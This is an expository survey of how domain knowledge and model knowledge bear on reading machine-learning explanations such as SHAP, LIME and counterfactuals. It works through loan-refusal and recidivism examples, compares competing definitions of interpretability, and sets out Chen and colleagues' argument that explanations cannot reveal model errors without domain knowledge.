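# The role of domain knowledge in interpreting machine-learning model explanations

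## What a model explanation says and what its reader must add

A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rules from past cases. Banks use such models to predict which borrowers will default, hospitals to identify suspicious X-rays, and chemists to predict which molecules will be toxic. Many models combine their inputs in ways that even their builders cannot follow. A model explanation is an attempt to show, in a statement or a picture, why a model gave a certain output. Reading one correctly may take domain knowledge, which is knowledge of the subject of the prediction, including how people collect and record its data. It may also take model knowledge, which is knowledge of how machine-learning models and explanation methods work. Researchers disagree about how much of each a reader needs, and about whether an explanation is useful to someone who knows nothing about the subject.

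Consider a refused loan. A bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 30%, and the bank turns down anyone above 25%. The explanation has two lines: low income adds 11 percentage points to the risk and high debt adds 9, starting from the 10% that the model predicts for applicants on average. (These are made-up figures, small enough to check by hand.)

A statistician who knows the method can see that the two lines account for the whole gap between 10% and 30%, and that they would change if the method compared the applicant with different people, but may not know whether income should outweigh debt for this borrower. A loan officer probably does, and might also notice that the income on file leaves out a second job, but could easily mistake the 11 points for a fixed penalty applied to every low earner. The applicant knows best why the income was low that year. *One Explanation Does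 Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) says that a refused applicant also wants to know which few things to change, while a loan officer wants to check that the model's recommendation is justified, and the two lines are not enough for either purpose.

### The main kinds of explanation

The two lines are a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its share in a prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, and *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, two well-known methods for producing feature attributions. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on them and fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation, and they hold only near that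 case. For images, a feature attribution is a saliency map, a heatmap over the pixels. On an X-ray, the map marks a region, and the radiologist has to work out what in that region could have mattered.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs, usually a small one, that would have produced a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) uses the example of a bank that refuses a loan at an income of £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. Several counterfactuals can be true of the same refusal, since the bank might also have approved a smaller loan.

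Example-based explanations show past cases that resemble the present one. Arya and colleagues suggest them for the loan officer, who can compare an approval with similar applicants the bank also approved. They may be almost useless to the applicant. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) argues that being told a credit score is like Person B's might help an engineer but does little for the person denied the loan. Concept-based explanations replace raw inputs with ideas people already have names for, so a verdict on a photograph of a skin lesion might be explained by "irregular border" rather than by thousands of pixels.

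Most model explanations are post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after training. An inherently interpretable model needs no such method because it is simple enough to read directly, like a scorecard that adds points for each missed payment. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of models that nobody can read directly. Researchers trace the internal steps that lead a neural network (a model built from layers of simple arithmetic units) to an output.

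### One attribution worked out

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the change in the prediction. SHAP needs the model's prediction for every combination of known and unknown features. For the applicant, these predictions are 10% with neither feature known, 18% with only the low income known, 16% with only the high debt known, and 30% with both known. SHAP then reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and measures how far each one moves the prediction.

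| Order of revealing | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 18 − 10 = 8 | 30 − 18 = 12 |
| Debt, then income | 30 − 16 = 14 | 16 − 10 = 6 |
| Average | 11 | 9 |

For any number of features the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out feature *i*, and *v(S)* is the prediction when only the features in *S* are known. With two features both weights equal one half, which gives the plain average in the table. With twenty features there are more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the result. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among attributions that add up in this way, only the Shapley values meet three conditions together: the shares sum to the prediction, a missing feature gets nothing, and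 a feature's share never falls when a change to the model makes that feature count for more.

The 11 points for income and 9 for debt are exact, but they measure something rather narrow. On its own, income moves the prediction by 8 points and debt by 6. Together they move it by 20, and the extra 6 points come from the combination. The method splits those 6 points evenly between the two features, but the final figures don't show the split. Nor do any of the four predictions show that an applicant who paid off the debt would see the risk fall by 9 points, to 21%, and get the loan. The 18% figure is the prediction with the debt unknown, and the calculation doesn't include a prediction for a low earner with little debt.

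The attribution also depends on how "unknown" is defined. The model cannot run without a debt figure, so when debt is unknown, the method fills in debts from other applicants and averages the predictions. It can draw those debts from all applicants or only from those who also have low incomes. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two choices are sure to agree only when the features are independent, and income and debt seldom are. Suppose low earners tend to carry more debt than other applicants. Filling in values from similar applicants might then raise the 18% to 24% and the 16% to 18%, which would make the attribution 13 points for income and 7 for debt, even though the model and the applicant had not changed. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every feature attribution rests on assumptions and that these should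 be reported with it.

The choice of comparison group can change which reason an explanation ranks first. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit-bureau records and examined a declined applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The late payments contributed most to the bad score when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. Revolving credit use contributed most when the comparison was with narrow passers who had more similar payment histories and used 27% of their revolving credit on average. US rules do not settle which comparison is right, because the official interpretation of Regulation B, which covers the reasons a lender must give for refusing credit, describes more than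 one comparison group. Choosing well requires an understanding of both the arithmetic and lending.

### What the numbers leave open about the applicant

These figures describe the model and are much less informative about the applicant. They do not show whether the income on file is correct or how much it adds to what the bank already knows. Sudjianto and Burakov distinguish a feature's contribution to a score from the evidence it supplies about default. For example, heavy card use may raise a score a good deal but add little evidence once the payment history is known, because both reflect the same financial trouble.

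The figures are also not advice, because an attribution does not measure cause and effect. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, observe that people need domain knowledge to turn a highlighted feature into a plan of action, and often use it without noticing. An applicant told to "increase your income" could seek a raise or a new job. A new job resets the length of employment, which may be another feature in the model, so the applicant could be refused again despite a higher salary.

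Lay readers tend to infer more from an explanation than it contains. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed people SHAP attributions for applications to raise a credit-card limit and asked ten questions, six of which could not be answered from the attributions. The 54 people who saw only the explanation and a short note on it got 67.6% of the answerable questions right but recognised only 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. In earlier interviews for the same project, one participant reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be low and should be raised.

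Another group practised beforehand with a chatbot that pointed out when a question went beyond the explanation and supplied one that could answer it. In the test, without the chatbot, that group recognised 65.7% of the unanswerable questions. Much of what these readers had lacked was therefore model knowledge, because the chatbot's corrections were about explanation methods, not lending. The study cannot show whether experience in lending would have protected them as well, because most participants reported little familiarity with either AI or credit-limit applications.

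### Kinds of knowledge

"Expert" and "lay" are crude labels for the three readers of the loan refusal. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) replaces them with a grid of three kinds of knowledge and three subjects. The kinds are formal (theory, from books and long training), instrumental (skill in applying the theory with tools) and personal (what someone has lived through or picked up on the job). Each can concern machine learning, the data domain or the "milieu", the paper's term for the surroundings in which people use the model, from the bank branch to the wider society. For the loan, the grid might look like this:

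| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | What a Shapley value averages | Running SHAP software and reading its plots | A modeller's memory of settings that gave odd results |
| Data domain | Theory of credit risk | Reading a credit file, verifying an income | Having lived on irregular pay |
| Milieu | The history of discrimination in lending | Experience with other automated services | A sense of how banks treat people like oneself |

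The grid's rows are, from top to bottom, knowledge of the model, knowledge of the domain, and knowledge of the setting where the model is used. The boundaries between them are not sharp. Suresh and colleagues found personal knowledge hard to place because dealing with banks is both a matter of credit and a part of ordinary life. But the grid shows that an applicant whom most schemes would call a "novice" can know things that nobody at the bank knows. Of 58 papers that Suresh and colleagues coded, 23 dealt with people who had practical skill in machine learning and only 4 with people who had formal knowledge of the setting.

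They also argue that an explanation of a loan decision is incomplete if it leaves out the social context. Their example is redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods, often Black ones, which has affected the data that lenders' models learn from. Including this context seems reasonable to require of the bank, but less reasonable as a requirement for reading the attribution. Someone who has never heard of redlining can still establish that the model adds 11 points for this income. The history may matter a lot, though, in deciding what the bank should do about those 11 points.

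### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince its reader even when it reflects the model poorly. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reaches its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness comes in degrees, since an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. Plausibility varies with the reader, and *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) explicitly makes it depend on the user's knowledge and biases. The loan officer may find "low income, plus 11" convincing when the applicant does not, but the explanation's faithfulness is the same for both.

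An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that classifies texts and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random meaningful words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, because the sillier-looking explanations would warn them off the bad outputs, yet every highlight would be false as an account of the model. Expert approval, such as a loan officer agreeing with an attribution, is evidence that an explanation is plausible. It doesn't prove faithfulness either, because a person who could see directly that an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation.

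Testing an explanation's faithfulness requires access to the model. A common test erases the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. Such tests make different assumptions and can give conflicting results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg want inherently interpretable models to face the same tests, because the claim that a model is inherently interpretable also needs to be checked.

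When a language model writes an explanation, it is harder to see what the explanation leaves out. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a fluent refusal letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from SHAP values. The letter lists the loan's 48-month term as the strongest factor, compared with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants, and suggests asking for a smaller sum. It scores 100% for correctly reporting the features' values, signs and ranking. That score measures whether the letter matches the figures it was written from, so the letter is only as faithful to the model as the SHAP values are. The SHAP values also do not establish that asking for a smaller sum would help.

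Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not show whether the model's reasoning is sound. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, describe a saliency map on a cancer image that highlights the name of the hospital. The map accurately shows what the model relied on, but the model should not have relied on it. Wachter and colleagues make a similar point with a person who trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. The trust may well vanish if the birthday were different, but this reveals nothing about who deserves trust.

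Finding out what a model does therefore takes different knowledge from judging whether it is right. For the refused loan, somebody who has access to the model and understands the explanation method can rerun the model to check whether it adds 11 points for this income relative to this comparison group. They need to know little about lending beyond the meaning of the feature names. Judging whether the model is right includes checking whether people with this income and debt default three times as often as the average applicant, which requires repayment records or somebody who knows the borrowers.

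## Competing definitions of interpretability

Researchers have proposed many definitions of interpretability, which differ in what they require a person to know. Some require only arithmetic, some mention a human without specifying what the human knows, and others require an expert in the subject of the prediction. Someone who can follow every step of a model's arithmetic but cannot tell whether the result is sensible has therefore interpreted the model under some definitions but not others.

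### A rule without labels and a model with too many

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints a five-item scoring rule that predicts whether someone released from prison will be arrested again within three years. A learning algorithm chose the items and the points. With letters in place of the feature names, the rule looks like this:

| Item | A | B | C | D | E |
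|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points if true | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

If A and D are true of a person, the score is 2 and the risk is 73.1%. Anyone who can add can work this out, but even a criminologist couldn't tell whether the rule is sensible.

A and B are two thresholds for the number of prior arrests. C is a prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance, D is release between the ages of 18 and 24, and E is release at 40 or older. These labels make it obvious that nobody can be both D and E, or pass the higher arrest threshold without passing the lower one. As a result, only 18 of the 32 combinations of these five yes-or-no items describe a possible person. A reader who has only the letters could compute a risk for the other 14 without noticing that they are impossible.

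The other test case is a linear model that predicts how toxic a molecule is from 200 chemical descriptors, which are numbers such as the molecule's weight or how readily it dissolves in fat. The model multiplies each descriptor by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y}=b+w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_{200}x_{200}$$

Its reader is a chemist who knows what every descriptor measures and has the labels that the lettered rule lacks, but there are far too many terms to keep in mind at once.

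### Definitions about following the calculation

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a much-cited paper by Lipton (2018), divides interpretability into transparency, which means understanding how a model works, and post hoc interpretability, which means having useful information about a model that need not reveal how it works. Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts or the algorithm that trained it. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". This requires arithmetic but no knowledge of the subject. The lettered rule is simulatable, but the chemist's model is not. Lipton denies that a model is interpretable just because it is linear, since a very large linear model may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

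In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Räz (2024) defends a similar idea called "functional interpretability", the degree to which people understand the function that a trained model computes from its inputs to its outputs. Räz sets aside whether the function accurately describes the world. People can grasp a function by changing an input and watching the output, by plotting it, or by recognising its form. By this standard, the lettered rule is about as interpretable as a useful model can be.

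The chemist's model does worse because, for Räz, interpretability declines as the number of inputs grows. But a linear model with many inputs is still somewhat interpretable, because the same change to a descriptor always moves the prediction by the same amount. Anyone who knows how the model behaves for one molecule therefore knows how it behaves for all of them. Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, lack this property. People understand a small tree by seeing how it divides up the cases, which, like understanding a linear model, requires no chemistry. Räz concludes that even this narrow notion of interpretability covers two ways of understanding a model.

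Physicists have drawn the sharpest distinction between interpretability and explainability. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define "interpretability" as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and call it "entirely data and domain-knowledge agnostic". They point out that Newton's law of gravity would be equally interpretable if the gravitational constant had a different value. They define "explainability" as the ability to connect an understanding of the model to existing knowledge of the field, which requires domain knowledge. By these definitions, the lettered rule is interpretable but not explainable. A real example comes from cosmology, where researchers describe the density of dark matter halos with formulas whose parameters they understand well, but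 cannot explain why the halos have that shape.

The distinction is slightly less sharp than the definitions suggest, because some of what a reader learns about a model's behaviour comes from knowing what its inputs are. Gambhir and colleagues also note that calling the gravitational constant "the strength of gravity" helps people predict roughly what a system will do without calculating it. The labels on the scoring rule help in the same way, because they show which scores can occur.

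Structural definitions appeal to people who build models, partly because they can turn them into a number. To find a short, accurate model, Rudin minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f\text{ misclassifies case }i]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

where *f* is the model, *n* is the number of past cases, and λ is how much accuracy the builder will give up to make the model one term shorter. If λ is 0.01, five terms cost 0.05. Two hundred terms would cost 2, which is more than the penalty for misclassifying every single case, so the procedure would never choose a model that long. Neither part of the formula changes if somebody replaces the feature names with letters.

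*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability by the kind of explanation it produces, a causal account of the network itself. This is therefore another definition that concerns the model more than its reader.

### Definitions that require meaningful features

Lipton's second form of transparency, decomposability, reverses both verdicts. A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation "admits an intuitive explanation". Lipton adds that this disqualifies some models with anonymous features, and the letters A to E are as anonymous as features get. The chemist's model passes, because the chemist can put each term into words. (Algorithmic transparency, the remaining form, concerns the training procedure, such as whether it provably arrives at a unique solution. Labels make no difference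 to it.)

Lipton warns against accepting decomposability uncritically. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. With 200 overlapping descriptors, the chemist will constantly face the same problem of knowing what a descriptor measures but not what its weight means.

Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, call a model explainable if a domain expert understands it and how to apply it to new cases, which requires that it use only the domain's own terms. A model that contains foreign terms is only quasi-explainable. A model is fully explained once the expert accepts it, both because it is accurate and because it fits what the expert knows from outside the dataset. One of their examples,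 which is very close to the lettered rule, assigns a case to class 1 if *x*₁ is above 5, *x*₂ is below 7 and *x*₃ is above 10. An expert can understand this rule, they write, if the three attributes have meaning in the domain.

The lettered rule is therefore quasi-explainable at best. With its labels restored, it might become explainable, and then explained if criminologists found it consistent with what they know. The model's status then depends on the experts' agreement, so a correct model that surprised every expert would remain unexplained. Kovalerchuk and colleagues accept this, and compare such models to Kepler's laws, which described the planets' orbits before physicists had a theory to explain them.

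More surprisingly, they would also reject the chemist's model. They argue that a weighted sum of unlike quantities, such as blood pressure and temperature, has no meaning in medicine, and that the weights depend on arbitrary units. In their example, one feature looks more important than another when it is measured in metres but less important when it is measured in decimetres. They are right that the weights depend on units, so it is a mistake to rank descriptors by their raw weights. But the conclusion seems too strong. Each weight converts its descriptor into the units of the prediction, so the 200 numbers that the model adds up are all amounts of predicted toxicity, and they stay the same whichever units the chemist uses for the descriptors. Doctors also combine unlike quantities. Rudin notes that physicians have developed hundreds of scoring systems, and such systems can put age and a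 symptom on a common scale by assigning points to each.

A different definition, which Kovalerchuk and colleagues take from Muggleton and colleagues (2018), measures comprehensibility by experiment. Members of some population study a rule briefly, then use it from memory to classify new cases. Their average accuracy is the rule's comprehensibility for that population. Nearly everyone will do well with the lettered rule if the new cases are lists of letters, but nobody can apply it if they are prison files. The chemist would do badly in either format, because hardly anyone can memorise 200 weights.

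The philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) discuss a nearly identical case in *What is Interpretability?*. They distinguish explaining from interpreting, which they define as "something that one does to an explanation to make it more understandable". In their view, a derivation of a model's output from its inputs and parameters is an explanation however long it is, so complexity can make a model harder to understand but never unexplainable. In their example, an explanation mentions a variable *v*, which means nothing to the reader until somebody finds out that it stands for "radiologically white tissue" and substitutes that phrase. Putting the labels back on the scoring rule is the same kind of interpretation, so the lettered rule is interpretable as long as somebody still has the key. The key is a very small piece of domain knowledge, which a data clerk could have without knowing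 anything about crime.

### Two recent formal definitions

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, complain that earlier definitions do not tell anyone how to build an interpretable model. In their own definition, *m* is the model, *h* is the user's way of reasoning, and τ translates the model's variables into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input *x*,

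$$\tau(m(x))=h(\tau(x))$$

In words, running the model and translating its answer gives the same result as translating the inputs and letting the user work out the answer. Someone who adds up points needs no translation of the lettered rule and could check all 32 combinations in a few minutes. The chemist's model would have about 10⁶⁰ combinations even if all 200 descriptors were yes-or-no items, which is too many to check. The proposed remedy is to check a smaller set of concepts that carry the same information about the output.

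Under this definition, any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation, so a lot depends on what *h* stands for. If *h* is the user's prediction of what the model will do, the definition is close to simulatability. It is also close to an older idea, which Barbiero and colleagues attribute to Kim, Khanna and Koyejo among others, that a method is interpretable if users can predict its results correctly and efficiently. But *h* could also be the user's own judgement about the world, as in the paper's example of a person deciding whether a number is even. In that case, the user has to agree with the model for the model to count as interpretable. A criminologist who read the labelled rule and saw that it was wrong about some group of people would therefore count as partly unable to interpret it, which is an odd result for anyone who wants interpretable models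 in order to find their mistakes.

A year later, an overlapping group, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), took a different approach in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. They describe a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time or computing power, and set three conditions. The model and the user must agree on what each concept means, the output must depend only on those concepts, and the model must combine them in ways the user can manage. Both test cases fail, the lettered rule because it shares no concepts with a criminologist, and the chemist's model because it combines too many concepts, even though it shares plenty with the chemist. Of all the definitions here, this one probably explains most clearly what is wrong with each model. It also makes interpretability depend on the user, so the lettered rule could satisfy all three conditions for a clerk who had worked with A to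 E for years and knew how to recognise them.

### Definitions that depend on the reader's purpose

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system "in understandable terms to a human". The definition does not specify which human, and their three levels of evaluation differ in who takes part, if anyone. In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts use the explanation in their real task or a part of it. In human-grounded evaluation, lay people can do a simplified task, which is cheaper. One such task is forward simulation, in which participants predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, "regardless of the true output". Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a measurable stand-in, such as the number of terms, preferably one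 that earlier experiments with people have validated.

The lettered rule would do extremely well in tests that involve no people and in tests with lay people, because it has five terms and anyone can simulate it. Lay readers could also say what would have to change to lower a score, although they would not know that removing D means waiting for the person to turn 25. But the letters would be almost useless to parole officers who had to use the rule to find bad predictions. The chemist's model might show the opposite pattern. It might do poorly on length and terribly when lay people try to simulate it, but perhaps decently when a chemist looks for predictions that make no sense.

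Whether the chemist would succeed has to be tested. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesize that experience affects a person's "cognitive chunks", the units into which people group information. A clinician may think of autism and ADHD together as developmental disorders, and a chemist might likewise see 200 descriptors as a couple of dozen facts about size, shape and charge. They also hypothesize that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what they already know to a smaller, more opaque one. They advise matching the evaluation to the claim, so a developer who has tested only whether laypeople can simulate a model should not advertise it as interpretable to doctors.

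In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) define the term as the use of models for "the extraction of relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data", which makes the domain part of what people are trying to learn. They judge an interpretation by its predictive accuracy (how well the model fits the data), its descriptive accuracy (how well the interpretation captures what the model learned) and its relevancy (whether it gives "insight for a particular audience into a chosen domain problem"). Replacing the labels in a rule with letters removes its relevancy but doesn't change its predictive accuracy, or its descriptive accuracy, which is perfect because the rule is its own description.

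The 200 weights also describe their model exactly, and they could be relevant to a chemist. Murdoch and colleagues would first want to know whether the weights are stable, since nobody should interpret weights that change if a few molecules are removed from the data. They accept that relevancy differs between readers. In genomics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model, although the interpretations should be consistent.

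Rudin does not think a general definition of interpretability is possible, because interpretability is "a domain-specific notion". An interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or follows the known structure of the domain. For example, a developer might require that more prior arrests never lower the predicted risk. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) turns this into a checklist of constraints written by industry experts, and a model counts as interpretable only if it satisfies them all.

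This approach needs domain expertise, but mostly from the people who set the constraints. The lettered rule still follows whatever structure its builders gave it, even though its reader cannot see that structure, so Rudin's definition, taken literally, might cover it. Rudin surely did not intend this, given how much she writes about "meaningful features". The chemist's model is too long by most standards, and Rudin criticises older methods that may use 200 conditions where 5 would be as accurate. But she also says that short models are not useful in every domain, and she counts lightly constrained models as partly interpretable. If chemists had fixed the direction of some effects in advance, their model might also count as partly interpretable.

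Karim, Mishra and colleagues (2018) claim most directly, in *Machine Learning Interpretability*, that readers need domain knowledge. They borrow Miller's definition of interpretability, the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision, and add that understanding the cause takes domain knowledge in the specific field. They argue by analogy that a cardiologist might be unable to interpret a chest X-ray that a radiologist can read, so interpretability in machine learning should be domain-specific too.

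The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a chest X-ray is evidence about a patient, while a model explanation is evidence about a model. The cardiologist also knows the heart well, and the heart is part of what the X-ray shows. But the radiologist has additional training in how bodies appear on X-rays, and the closest equivalent for a model explanation may be knowledge of the explanation method. The example therefore shows that readers need the right training, but not that the training has to be in the subject of the prediction. Karim and colleagues also regard linear models with many features as uninterpretable, which suggests that their chemist's domain knowledge would not be enough.

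The table applies each definition to the two cases. "Partly" means that the definition allows for degrees.

| Definition | What the reader must know | Lettered rule | 200 descriptors, read by a chemist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton, simulatability | Arithmetic | Yes | No |
| Lipton, decomposability | What each feature means | No | Yes |
| Räz | How to grasp a function | Yes | Partly |
| Gambhir and colleagues, interpretability | Nothing about the domain | Yes | Partly |
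| Gambhir and colleagues, explainability | The domain | No | Partly |
| Kovalerchuk and colleagues, explainable | The domain, as an expert | No | No |
| Erasmus and colleagues | Varies with the reader | Yes, if the key exists | Yes, with simplification |
| Barbiero and colleagues (2025) | Varies with the user | Yes, for someone adding points | Hard to check |
| Barbiero and colleagues (2026) | The model's concepts | No | No |
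| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Not specified | Depends on the evaluation | Depends on the evaluation |
| Murdoch and colleagues | Enough to gain insight | No | Possibly |
| Rudin | Depends on the domain | Yes, if taken literally | Only with suitable constraints |
| Karim and colleagues | The domain | No | No |

### What remains when the words are fixed

Gambhir and colleagues write that interpretability has nothing to do with domain knowledge, while Karim and colleagues write that it is impossible without it. They could still agree that anybody can compute the lettered rule's score, that the letters hide what the score has to do with crime, and that a person who knows about crime could start to judge the rule if the labels were restored. They disagree about which of these abilities to call interpretation. Räz differs from Murdoch and colleagues in the same way, since Räz sets aside the relation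 between the model and the world, and Murdoch and colleagues treat it as the thing to learn about. Much of the dispute over domain knowledge is therefore about wording, and would go away if authors wrote "can predict the output" or "can tell whether the output makes sense" instead of "interpretable", and named the reader they had in mind.

Krishnan would drop the word "interpretability" altogether. *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that the term and its relatives lack precise meanings when applied to algorithms, which makes them poor tools for solving the problems that led people to want interpretability. Some of those problems do have other solutions. For example, an auditor can check whether a scoring rule for predicting arrests makes more mistakes about one ethnic group than another by comparing its predictions with later arrests, without interpreting the rule. Erasmus and colleagues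 find the point about other solutions compelling but reply that it is no reason to give up on defining the term. That seems right, because an auditor who finds a difference will usually want to know which item in the rule causes it and whether that item belongs there.

Making every definition relative to a reader also has a drawback. In a separate book chapter, Räz (2024) names radical subject-dependence as a threat to the objectivity of explanations, while accepting that there are several notions of interpretability. If interpretability depends only on the reader, a model can become interpretable without changing, because the reader has learned more. This is misleading only when a claim doesn't specify the reader and the task, as when a company simply describes its product as interpretable.

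Agreeing on terms would not settle other disagreements, such as how much domain knowledge a reader needs to judge a model. The lettered rule shows that a reader needs some, but the letters prevent readers from using even the knowledge that ordinary adults have. With the labels restored, a lay reader can see that the rule treats young people as riskier than people over 40, and may find that plausible. Deciding whether an arrest under a local ordinance deserves as many points as being under 25 is harder, and might take someone who knows how the local police use those ordinances. The definitions that mention a "domain expert" do not establish how much knowledge is required within the range between these two readers.

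It is also unclear whether being able to follow a model helps people notice when it is wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim list the connection between simplified tasks and real ones as an open problem. A reader who simulates a rule perfectly will reproduce its mistakes, and needs other information to recognize them.

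## The argument that explanations cannot reveal errors without domain knowledge

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that an explanation derived from a model alone cannot help a reader who knows nothing about the subject to find the model's errors. They offer a proof whose premises are explicit enough to test one at a time.

The proof needs five symbols. The true labelling *f* gives each case *X* its correct answer *Y*. The model *g* gives it a prediction *Ŷ*. The model error *z* is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match:

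$$z(X)=\mathbf{1}[f(X)\neq g(X)]$$

A method such as LIME or SHAP computes the explanation *E* from *g*. *H* stands for the reader's "task-specific intuitions", such as knowing where the prostate lies in a scan or believing that older people are less likely to reoffend. *H* is a little broader than domain knowledge because it includes false beliefs, but it excludes general abilities, such as telling the colours of a heatmap apart.

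People have their own approximations of *f*, *g* and *z*, and experiments measure how good these are. Asking people to guess the model's prediction, which is called forward simulation, measures their understanding of *g*, while asking them whether a defendant will reoffend measures their understanding of *f*. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 earlier papers and found that every quantitative measure of understanding concerned *f*, *g* or *z*.

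The argument applies mainly to discovery tasks, in which the reader does not know the right answer. These include spotting fake hotel reviews, predicting reoffending, lending, and many medical decisions. In an emulation task, such as sorting news articles by topic, the model imitates human judgement and the reader already knows the answer. Chen and colleagues treat the two kinds of task as ends of a spectrum. In a pure emulation task, anyone who sees the prediction can tell whether it is wrong, so an explanation adds nothing about that case, although it may help a developer work out why the model failed.

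### From the premises to the theorems

The argument rests mainly on three premises. First, the explanation comes from *g* alone. Second, the prediction is the best that *g* can produce, so *g* contains no unused information that would improve it. Third, the reader's understanding stays fixed and concerns one new case at a time.

Theorem 1 is about a reader who has not yet seen the model's prediction. An explanation can help this reader work it out. For example, a reader who knows nothing about lending can still find the risk the model predicts for the refused loan by adding up the attribution.

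Theorem 2 is about a reader who has seen the prediction. Without assumptions about *H*, the explanation cannot improve this reader's understanding of the true answer or of the model's errors any further. The reason is that the explanation depends only on the model and the case, so

$$P(Y\mid X,g,E)=P(Y\mid X,g)$$

The equation means that someone who already has the case and the model learns nothing more about the true answer from the explanation. It also holds with *z* in place of *Y*. A reader with no other information can do no better than accept every prediction, which makes them right exactly as often as the model. Chen and colleagues conclude that complementary performance is therefore impossible in discovery tasks without some assumption about *H*.

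One example used to argue that explanations cannot reveal errors without domain knowledge is an alien who reads no human language and has to sort articles by topic. The model labels an article "sports" and the explanation highlights "basketball". The alien can learn that the model associates this string with that label, and so get better at predicting the model's labels. But the alien does not know whether articles containing the string are really about sport, and would find it equally reasonable if the explanation highlighted "the".

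*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves a more general result than Theorem 2. An explanation computed from a case and the model's prediction cannot improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who sees both and knows exactly how they relate to the true answer across all cases. If this reasoner has all of the model's inputs, the prediction adds nothing either. The equation above therefore holds for an oncologist as well as the alien. Explanations can help only because real people don't extract all the information in a case file, so the argument for domain knowledge depends on what it lets them do with an explanation.

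### Judging relevance and judging mechanism

Chen and colleagues describe two ways *H* can help. The reader can judge relevance, meaning whether the model used information that ought to matter. If an explanation shows that a prediction of reoffending relied on race, a reader may suspect the prediction is wrong. The reader can also judge mechanism, meaning whether the model used the information correctly. Education is relevant to reoffending, but a reader who believes educated people reoffend less will distrust a model that predicts reoffending because of a defendant's degree.

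In both cases the explanation lets the reader use knowledge they already had but could not apply. A loan officer may know that long employment is a good sign, but this gives no reason to doubt a refusal until an explanation shows that the model counted long employment against the applicant. If the decisions that readers doubt in this way tend to be wrong, readers get better at recognising the model's errors. In a yes-or-no task, a reader who recognises an error also knows the right answer.

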